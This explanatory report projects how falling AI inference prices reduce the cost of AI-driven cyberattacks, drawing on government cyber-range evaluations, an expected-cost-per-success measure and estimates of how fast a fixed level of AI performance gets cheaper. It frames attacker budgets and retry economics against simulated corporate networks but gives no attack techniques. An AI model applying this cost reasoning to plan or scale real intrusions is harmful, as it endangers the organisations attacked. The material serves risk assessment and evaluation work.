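# Projecting the Falling Cost of Offensive Cyber Capability from AI Inference Prices

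## What is the cost of a fixed cyber capability, and how is it measured?

The cost of an offensive cyber capability is the average amount someone must spend to achieve a stated result against a computer system, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking control of a network. When an AI model does the work, much of that money goes to running the model. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen several-fold a year, so an attack that is expensive when evaluators first observe it may soon be cheap.

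Suppose an AI agent can reach some attack objective today for $300 per success. If the cost falls by a factor of ten each year, the same result will cost $30 in one year, $3 in two and 30 cents in three. Many criminals can already afford $300, so the change affects how often they attack more than whether they attack. A budget of $30,000 buys 100 successes at $300 each, or 100,000 at 30 cents.

Sums of this size are realistic. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6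 Astra. These costs were measured under laboratory conditions, with the models' safeguards switched off by AISI. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also points out that nobody was on duty to respond to the intrusion.

Evaluators test a model at one date's prices, but decisions based on the test, such as which safeguards a developer must build, take effect months or years later, when prices are different. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, explains why a lower price matters even if attackers learn no new tricks. Many organisations are safe from expert intrusion only because skilled attackers are few and have richer targets, and they lose this protection when successful attacks become cheap. Irregular gives the example of a software company with 50 employees.

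### Tokens, runs and token budgets

Language models process text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI. Developers charge per million tokens, and they charge more for output (what the model writes, including reasoning the user never sees) than for input (what it reads). Most also discount cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier step. For GPT-6.2 Astra, ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input.

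An agent is a model connected to software that lets it issue a command, read the result and choose the next command. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Because the agent rereads its earlier work at every step, a long run consumes far more tokens than it produces. Zorz reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, or about 55 million words. Dividing $168 by that figure gives about $2.30 per million tokens, well below the list price of fresh input. Only cached input costs less than $2.30, so at list prices at least three quarters of the tokens must have been cached. List prices are therefore a poor guide to what an agent's tokens cost. The useful figure is the blended price, which is the total bill divided by all the tokens used.

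A token budget is the maximum number of tokens an agent may use in one run, and it keeps a stuck agent from running indefinitely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens together, and reports budgets of 50 million tokens for single cyber tasks and 100 million for a simulated network. It warns that a run may fail only because the budget ran out, which is most likely on long tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task.

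### Narrow tasks, cyber ranges and The Last Ones

Evaluators use two main kinds of test. A narrow cyber task is a self-contained test of one skill, such as finding a flaw in software. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them, ranging from problems for a technically minded non-expert to those for someone with more than ten years in the field. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must carry out a long chain of steps, each depending on the last.

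AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network of about 20 hosts (individual machines) across four subnets. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with initial access to the network and works alone, usually within a budget of 100 million tokens. Evaluators record how many steps it completes on average and how often it completes all 32. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By that summer, the two strongest models tested completed it in six and seven runs out of ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by AISI and its US government counterpart.

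The range is easier than most real targets. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also deliberately planted a route through the range, whereas Zero Energy has no planted route.

With tests like these, evaluators can define a fixed capability level, which is a standard of performance that stays the same while the models that reach it change. A level such as "finishes The Last Ones in six runs out of ten, using at most 100 million tokens per run" is precise enough to put a price on, unlike "can attack a corporate network."

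Token counts alone are not enough to work out what a capability costs. AISI found that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The DeepSeek run cost about a seventieth as much, but it did not get nearly as far along the attack chain, so the two prices are not for the same capability.

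### Expected cost per success

The measure that deals with this is expected cost per success, which Irregular proposed for AI security testing in December 2025. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines it as the total cost of all runs, failures included, divided by the number of successful runs. Split into its three components, it reads:

**expected cost per success = (tokens per run × price per token) ÷ success rate**

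If an agent uses 20 million tokens per run at a blended price of $1.50 per million, each run costs $30. If one run in ten succeeds, the expected cost per success is $30 ÷ 0.10 = $300. Halving the tokens, halving the price, or doubling the success rate would each reduce it to $150. Doing all three would reduce it to $37.50.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same ratio for language models in general, on the grounds that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability R, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average. The actual number of attempts can vary a good deal. In the $300 example, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who wanted to be 95% sure would have to budget for 29 runs, or $870.

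Irregular illustrates the measure with two of its own challenges, attempted by a leading model of the time:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

An attacker who can keep trying can get a working attack for a few hundred dollars even at success rates of 2% and 4%, which would earn the model almost no credit on a conventional scorecard. In Irregular's simplest example, a task that succeeds in 1% of runs at $1 a run costs $100 per success on average. The challenge with the 4% success rate costs more per success than the one with the 2% rate because each run costs ten times as much.

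Nearly all of the money is spent on failed runs. A successful run stops when the agent reaches the goal, but a failed one can continue until it hits the step limit. Irregular set that limit at 1,000 steps for the second challenge, compared with 100 for the first, so part of the $965 reflects the evaluator's choice of limit. If every success on the second challenge came within the first $15 of a run's spending, stopping all runs at $15 would cut the expected cost to about $350.

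AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found this effect in tests on difficult challenges. As the budget per run grows, the cost per success first falls because more runs finish, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The lowest cost per success is the best estimate of what an economical attacker would pay. The budget that achieves it may not be the one with the highest success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Success is six times as likely with the larger budget, but if failed runs use up their budgets, each success takes well over 100 million tokens, compared with about 40 million at the smaller budget.

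A model that never succeeds has an infinite expected cost. This is a sensible way to mark a task as out of reach, but the result depends on how hard the evaluators tried. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since spending $10,000 without a success is much stronger evidence that the task is out of reach than spending $2. Small samples also make cost estimates imprecise. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, which suggests ten runs, or up to a billion tokens, per success. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average could be anywhere from about two to 400 runs per success.

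An average cost over many tasks can also mislead if it leaves out unsolved tasks. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an average cost per success on Irregular's challenges of $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for avoiding detection. These averages exclude the unsolved challenges, whose cost was unknown and possibly very high.

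The measure suits attackers who have many possible targets, can try again after a failure and suffer little if someone notices. It is less suitable when a single failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off the route, as when a state's intelligence service targets one particular system. In such cases, the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more than the price.

### The price of a fixed level and the price of the best

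Two costs are easy to confuse, and they can move in opposite directions. One is the cost of a fixed capability level, which Erol and colleagues define as the lowest expected cost per success among all available models and a human expert. New models only add options, so this minimum can fall or stay the same but cannot rise.

That conclusion assumes old models remain available at or below their old prices, but a developer can withdraw a model or raise its price. The assumption is safer for open-weight models, because copies stay in circulation whatever the developer does, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

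The other is the cost of the best performance available at a given date, which may well rise. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Falcon Internet calculates is 2.5 times the price of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the extra money bought a capability that the older model could not provide at any level of spending the testers tried. The newest models also keep improving with very large token budgets, which raises the cost of measuring their best performance.

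A model that costs more per token does not always cost more per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, at identical token prices, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. At the models' actual prices, a successful GPT-6 Astra run would be cheaper only if it used less than 40% as many tokens, in the same mix of input and output.

Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell from $429 to $168, a factor of about 2.6. List prices fell by a factor of 1.25, from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output. Every completed run succeeded with both models, so the success rate did not contribute to the drop. The remaining factor of about two must have come from using fewer tokens or from a larger share of tokens being billed at the cached rate.

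### How to express a rate of decline

The annual reduction factor is the number by which the cost of a fixed capability level is divided each year. If the cost today is C and the factor is r, the cost after t years is C ÷ rᵗ. The halving time, in months, is 12 × log 2 ÷ log r.

| Annual reduction factor | Fall per year | Halving time | $300 after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
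| 2 | 50% | 12 months | $150 | $75 | $37.50 |
| 3 | 67% | 7.6 months | $100 | $33 | $11 |
| 10 | 90% | 3.6 months | $30 | $3 | $0.30 |
| 30 | 97% | 2.4 months | $10 | $0.33 | $0.01 |

Percentages hide the differences between fast rates of decline. After three years, a cost that falls 90% a year is about 37 times as high as one that started at the same level and falls 97% a year. Irregular's remark that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year implies a tenfold annual fall, but it is an illustration and not a measurement.

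Studies often report a change over a period other than a year. If a cost falls by a factor of f over m months, the annual reduction factor is f raised to the power 12/m. A fourfold fall over eight months is 4 to the power 1.5, or eightfold a year, rather than the sixfold that simple proportion would give. When the period is short, a small error in the measured fall produces a large error in the annual factor. A twofold fall over two months converts to a factor of 64 a year, but a 1.8-fold fall converts to 34 and a 2.2-fold fall to 113.

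The factors for the three components multiply. If the price per token falls threefold in a year, tokens per run halve and the success rate doubles, cost per success falls twelvefold. Because the success rate cannot exceed 100%, greater reliability can cut cost per success at most tenfold for an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs. The newest models already succeed every time on Zero Energy, so the cost there can fall further only if they use fewer tokens or the tokens get cheaper.

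## How fast has the price of a fixed level of AI performance fallen?

Most of the evidence on how fast AI is getting cheaper comes from tests of science, mathematics and programming, which researchers have given to hundreds of models. The broadest recent estimate, from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), is that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. Other published estimates range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year. An attack that costs $300 today would cost about $180 in a year at the low end of that range and 33 cents at the high end. Differences in method explain much of this gap. The estimate based on tasks closest to a cyber agent's work is also one of the least certain.

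### The price per token at a fixed score

Most later studies build on one that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published in March 2025. Its researchers chose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and used one model's score on it as the fixed level. They went through later models in order of release and kept each one that scored at least as well and cost less per token than any before it. Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time. Such a line represents a constant percentage fall, and its slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

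One of the levels is GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Release | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
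| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The price on the fitted line falls about 660-fold in 21 months, from $53.03 to $0.08. That is about 40-fold a year, the figure that Epoch AI reports. The actual prices fell less, from $37.50 to $0.12, or 27-fold a year.

The two figures differ because prices did not fall at a steady rate. Nearly all of the decline came in the first 14 months, and between May and December 2024 the lowest price fell by one cent. At the earlier pace, it would have dropped another 17-fold in those seven months. Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scores far above the GPT-4 level, so 12 cents bought better performance in December than 13 cents had in May. A factor of 40 is a fair average over the whole period, but it would have been a poor forecast for the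 second half of 2024.

The prices in the table are weighted averages of input and output prices. GPT-4 cost $30 for input and $60 for output, which averages to $37.50 at three input tokens per output token. A cyber agent has a different mix because most of its billed tokens are text it rereads, which is billed at the cached rate.

Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. By the prices in its table, the steepest fall, close to 900-fold a year, was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. That estimate rests on only four models released within seven months, and without the last of them, Phi 4, the factor drops to about 30. Prices fell much more slowly in the longest series, for matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That price went from $60 per million tokens in November 2021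 to 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of about tenfold a year.

Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest price falls had come in the previous year and might not last. In a footnote to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it later acknowledged that the study doesn't account for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, and that the results are probably unusually vulnerable to developers training their models towards the tests. In that article, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

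### The cost of running a whole test

A reasoning model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens, the cost per question only halves, while a study of token prices would record a tenfold fall.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) deal with this by calculating the cost of running the whole benchmark. They first released the study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. For each model, they multiply the tokens used on the test, including reasoning tokens, by the lowest prices any provider charged at the time. The prices come from archived web pages and cover April 2024 to November 2025. This measure is close to expected cost per success because models with the same score have the same success rate, so both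 costs fall by the same factor.

Few models have exactly the same score, so the team uses a regression to compare them as if they did:

**ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε**

Here, cost is the price of running the benchmark with a particular model at a particular date, and β₀ is a constant that sets the general level of costs. The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), with the score written as a fraction. It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. The coefficient β₁ measures how much cost rises with score. The date t is in years, so β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a fixed score. The term ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The annual reduction factor is e^(−β₂). For GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, which gives a factor of 5.3.

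The main results exclude any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier model, because nobody choosing on this test alone would pick the later one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Annual reduction factor | 90% interval | Data points | Factor with all models included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8 |
| AIME (mock papers) | Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0 |
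| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 4.7 | 0.68 to 32 | 13 | 1.6 |

SWE-bench Verified is the most relevant benchmark for cyber projections because it requires an agent to fix real faults from public code repositories, navigating unfamiliar code over many steps. The estimated factor by which the price of a fixed level of performance on it falls each year has an interval from 0.68 to 32. A factor below 1 means that the price rises, so the interval is compatible with no fall at all, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. If the cost of a $300 attack changed at this rate, it could be anywhere from $9 to about $440 after one year. Using all 21 data points narrows the interval to between 0.37 and 6.9, but it still includes a rise.

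A further weakness of the SWE-bench figure is that it uses current cache prices for every date, because the team had no record of past ones. Cached tokens make up a significant part of the cost of that test, as they do for cyber agents. Using current prices may not distort the figure much, since developers seldom change the price of an existing model, but the study contains almost no direct evidence on the kind of token that agents use most.

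Costs have fallen much faster on other programming tests. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given accuracy on it halved about every two months, which is roughly a 64-fold drop per year. Reaching GPT-4's accuracy cost about 60 cents per task with GPT-4 itself and about a seventh of a cent with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the cost of a given accuracy halved about every 1.4 months.

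These halving times depend heavily on how the line is fitted. Ordinary regression treats all the scatter as error in the costs and gives a halving time of 2.4 months on both tests. Treating the scatter as error in the dates instead gives 1.7 months on WeirdML and 1.0 on Aider Polyglot. Aider Polyglot has only about a year of data, and the two methods imply that its costs fall by a factor of anywhere from 31 to more than 3,000 a year. A WeirdML task also takes just five calls to the model, whereas Irregular allowed its agents up to 1,000 steps on one cyber challenge. There is little data on such long tasks, and the fast cost declines on short programming tasks do not make up for that.

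Erol and colleagues measured the price of a correct answer directly, using the cost-of-pass ratio, which counts failed attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite their results, in which the price fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024. The first rate is more than seven times the second, although both are mathematics tests.

### Costs fall fastest for levels that models have only just reached

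Costs have also fallen much faster at high levels of performance than at low ones, which a single rate for "AI" obscures. Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond scores into bands and tracked the cheapest models in each. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI had earlier found the same pattern in token prices.

Roodman and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, found evidence that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The longer report behind their article, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers the period since 2023. On average, the cost of a score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline slowed from 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) soon after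 a model first reached the score to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They tentatively suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up.

This slowdown makes a big difference to a forecast. Suppose the rate declines steadily, on a logarithmic scale, from 75 to 4.7 over the two years. The cost would then fall about 37-fold in the first year and ninefold in the second, or about 350-fold in total. Someone who extended the initial rate over both years would predict a fall of more than 5,600-fold. The flat average of 13, by contrast, understates the first year's fall by a factor of almost three.

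In the article's most striking example, the price fell at six times the average rate. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model from the same company, matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year. Prices fell slowest for the games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. None of the five benchmarks tests programming or agents.

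The hardest performance levels are usually the newest, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of age. Erol and colleagues found that cost fell more slowly on AIME 2024, the harder of their two tests, which does not fit a simple rule that costs fall faster at harder levels. Still, if cyber costs follow the pattern that Roodman and Bye found, the cost of a capability that models have only just acquired, such as breaking into Zero Energy, would be starting its steepest decline.

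### Why the estimates disagree

The slowest estimate comes from an economist's price index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and uses it to track the list price of a token at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The index fell during 2025 but not in the first seven months of 2026.

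| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | A token, at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark, at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7 to 11.7 |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer | Up to early 2025 | 3.2 and 24.5 |
| WeirdML | A task, at a given accuracy | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 33 to 146 |
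| Aider Polyglot | A task, at a given accuracy | About a year, to mid-2025 | 31 to 3,200 |
| Roodman and Bye | A question, at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| Zhu | A token, at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

For an attacker's costs, estimates based on the price of completed work deserve more weight than those based on the price of tokens. In science and mathematics, they mostly show falls of between 3-fold and 25-fold, and 13-fold is a reasonable central figure for the recent past. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from a neuroscience software company, reports a faster fall of about 30-fold over the year to August 2026, also based on costs per task. The only figure for long agentic work is the 4.7-fold fall from SWE-bench Verified, which could easily be several times too high or too low.

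#### Tokens and tasks

Token prices overstate the fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance when newer models use more tokens, which is the objection to Epoch AI's 2025 study, and understate it when they use fewer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year, even though the price per token must have nearly tripled.

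Zhu also tried to track the price of a completed task and found no clear evidence of a fall. This is only weak evidence against the 13-fold estimate. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's estimate accounts for different reasoning settings and token budgets, so it can capture savings from running a model more economically.

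#### The period

Prices fall in steps when new models arrive, so the measured rate of decline depends on the period studied. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The prices of models already on sale hardly changed.

The same effect helps explain why the MIT factors are so much lower than Epoch AI's. At GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the price per million tokens had already fallen 75-fold, from $37.50 to 50 cents, by March 2024, the month before the MIT data begin. A study of that level with the same starting date as the MIT data would include only the later, smaller fall from 50 cents to 12 cents.

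#### The sample and the method

Different methods can give quite different rates from the same data. In an earlier analysis of 2025 prices for open-weight models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found an average fall of about 12-fold a year when they tracked the cheapest model in each band of scores, but 3- to 4-fold when they ran a regression on all the models within a range of scores. They also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. That would favour cyber agents, which use far more input than output, provided the price of cached input has fallen as well.

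An attacker needs only the cheapest model that works, so methods that track the cheapest models suit this question better than market averages. This difference explains part of the gap between Zhu's index and the other estimates. Among models above the January 2025 median capability, the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year, and among those above the 75th percentile, 2.3-fold. Yet for 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu's method gives a fall of about 7-fold, or 21-fold with more weight on heavily used models. The choice of models can evidently change the estimate by an order of magnitude.

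The cheapest model that matches a score on one test may fall well short on another. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier at five times the token price. It reports that Luna did better on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work but worse on 14 of the 23 tests overall. On a test of recalling details from very long texts, Luna scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. A cyber agent may need to recall something it read millions of tokens ago, so a study based on the agentic and professional tests could report a price fall that would not apply to an attacker on a large network.

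#### Contamination

Benchmarks lose their value when their questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data of new models. A small, cheap model can then match an older model's score without matching its ability, so the price of a fixed level of performance appears to fall faster than it does.

Zhu tested for contamination in the benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones. Of the nine the test could cover, six behaved differently for newer models in a way consistent with contamination. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the spacing of their capability scores. On the new scale, a given gain in capability went with a smaller difference in price, so the models' improvement counted for less in the index. The estimated annual price decline shrank from 59% to 32% when capability scores were taken at face value. Under Zhu's main method,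 which allows for error in the scores, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Cheap models may have an advantage on benchmarks even without leaked questions. Developers often make them by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI observes that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. Such a model can score as well as a larger one on an exam, where a mistake loses one mark, but fail on a cyber range, where a mistake that the agent cannot recover from ends the attack. Rates of price decline measured on exams are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how quickly small models take over this kind of work.

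## Why do these prices fall, and can the fall continue?

The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls because developers learn to do the same work with less computation, computation gets cheaper, and competition pushes prices closer to cost. Researchers may keep finding more efficient methods for years, but competition stops lowering prices once sellers have no profit margin left to cut. A forecast of attack costs therefore depends on how much of the past decline came from each cause.

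### Smaller models

The cost of producing a token depends heavily on the model's size, because a larger model usually does more arithmetic per token. Distillation transfers much of a large model's ability to a small one by training the small model on worked solutions the large one wrote. Developers can also train a small model on far more data than its size would normally justify, which adds a one-time training cost but makes every later use cheaper.

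Both methods use extra training computation to reduce the computation needed per use, and each further reduction takes more training than the last. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the computation per use tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training computation. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, the combined hundredfold reduction would take 100 to 10,000 times as much.

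A third method uses only part of a large model at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models offered much of the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high spending. At the lowest levels of accuracy, ordinary models were cheaper.

### Cheaper serving

Providers have found many ways to get more tokens out of the same chips when they serve a model (run it for users after training). In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one by one. Other techniques compress the model's stored record of the text it has already processed, which grows very large in a long agent run. Many of these techniques require no change to the model, so they also make older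 open-weight models cheaper to run.

OpenAI now uses its own models for this work. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level programs that run on the company's chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient. According to a more detailed OpenAI account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post (Willison, 2026), chips had been sitting idle while data moved around, and Sol found calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel.

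### Fewer tokens per task

Newer models often need less written reasoning to reach the same answer. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made its model's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A higher price per token can offset much of this saving. GPT-5.2 needed 8.6 times fewer tokens than o4-mini to reach the same FrontierMath score, but each token cost about 2.9 times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. GPT-5.2 ran on a low reasoning setting and o4-mini on a high one, so in effect a buyer could replace a model that reasoned at length with one that cost more per token but reasoned briefly.

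Savings from shorter reasoning and savings from smaller models can work against each other. A model may need fewer steps partly because it is larger, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a larger model costs more per step. Multiplying the best reported savings of each kind would therefore exaggerate the total.

When an agent takes fewer steps, its costs fall more than proportionally. If it rereads all its earlier work at every step and each step adds the same amount of text, halving the steps cuts the rereading to about a quarter. OpenAI also credits better management of this stored context, which helps agents avoid repeating finished work.

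### Cheaper hardware and thinner margins

Each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30% a year.

To run an agent, chips must do arithmetic, move data in and out of memory, and pass data to one another. An analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, from November 2026, found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures cost. Their ratio suggests that a given amount of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, a gain that a hardware estimate based on arithmetic alone would miss.

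Margins matter most when a capability is new and its developer has no rivals. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell suddenly for closed models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, but not for open-weight models with similar scores. This looks like the effect of new competition among the closed models.

### How much each cause contributes

Developers rarely publish their costs, so Gundlach and colleagues use prices to infer how much each cause contributes to the fall. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running the model. A fall in open-weight prices should then reflect better technology rather than lower profit margins. Dividing that fall by the fall in hardware costs leaves the part due to algorithms. Comparing closed models with open-weight ones gives a rough measure of competition's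 effect.

| Annual reduction factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME (mock papers) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Remainder, attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The first factor is the product of the last three. The remainder here compares open-weight models with all models, including the open-weight ones, so it probably understates the effect of competition on closed models.

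The usual summary of these results is that algorithms cut costs about threefold a year and hardware cuts them 1.3-fold. The table has 1.4 for hardware because a 30% fall in cost means dividing by 1.43. However, the title of the hardware study that the MIT team cites describes a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic part to about 3.5 or 3.6. This change is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% intervals for the algorithmic part run from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME.

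"Algorithms" here covers everything that is neither hardware nor margin, including distillation and better training data. Some of this progress required larger training budgets. The result also depends on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. Across all open-weight models, including the poor-value ones omitted from the table, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvement alone would give. They think this is because many developers optimise for other goals, such as speed. They could not break the decline down by cause for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to cyber work, because nearly all the models tested on it were closed.

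Other evidence somewhat supports a figure near three. Tadepalli points out that the MIT estimate rests on a small set of open-weight models over a short period, and averages it with three estimates of progress in training efficiency. Two of those are similar, at about 2.7-fold a year for language models and 2.5-fold for image recognition. The third is only 1.1-fold, because it excludes improvements that depend on a model's scale. The weighted average is 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a forum post, gives a much higher 16- to 60-fold by one method, though its author's overall estimate is about 20-fold and the author has little confidence in any particular number.

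### What happened to prices in 2026

Hardware became more expensive to rent in early 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the hourly price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, and that the cloud company CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20%. For renters, the 48% rise he reported in Blackwell prices would cancel slightly more than a year of hardware progress at the MIT team's rate.

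Some developers also raised their prices. The Chinese company Zhipu AI raised its token prices by 83% in early 2026 and then announced a further 8% increase for its latest models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, had already grown from 3% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. Many of Zhipu's models are open-weight, so this weakens the assumption that such models always sell close to cost. When margins widen, prices fall more slowly than costs, and the MIT method would understate technical progress. If prices stayed constant while margins rose from 3% to 19%, the method would miss a 1.2-fold fall in costs.

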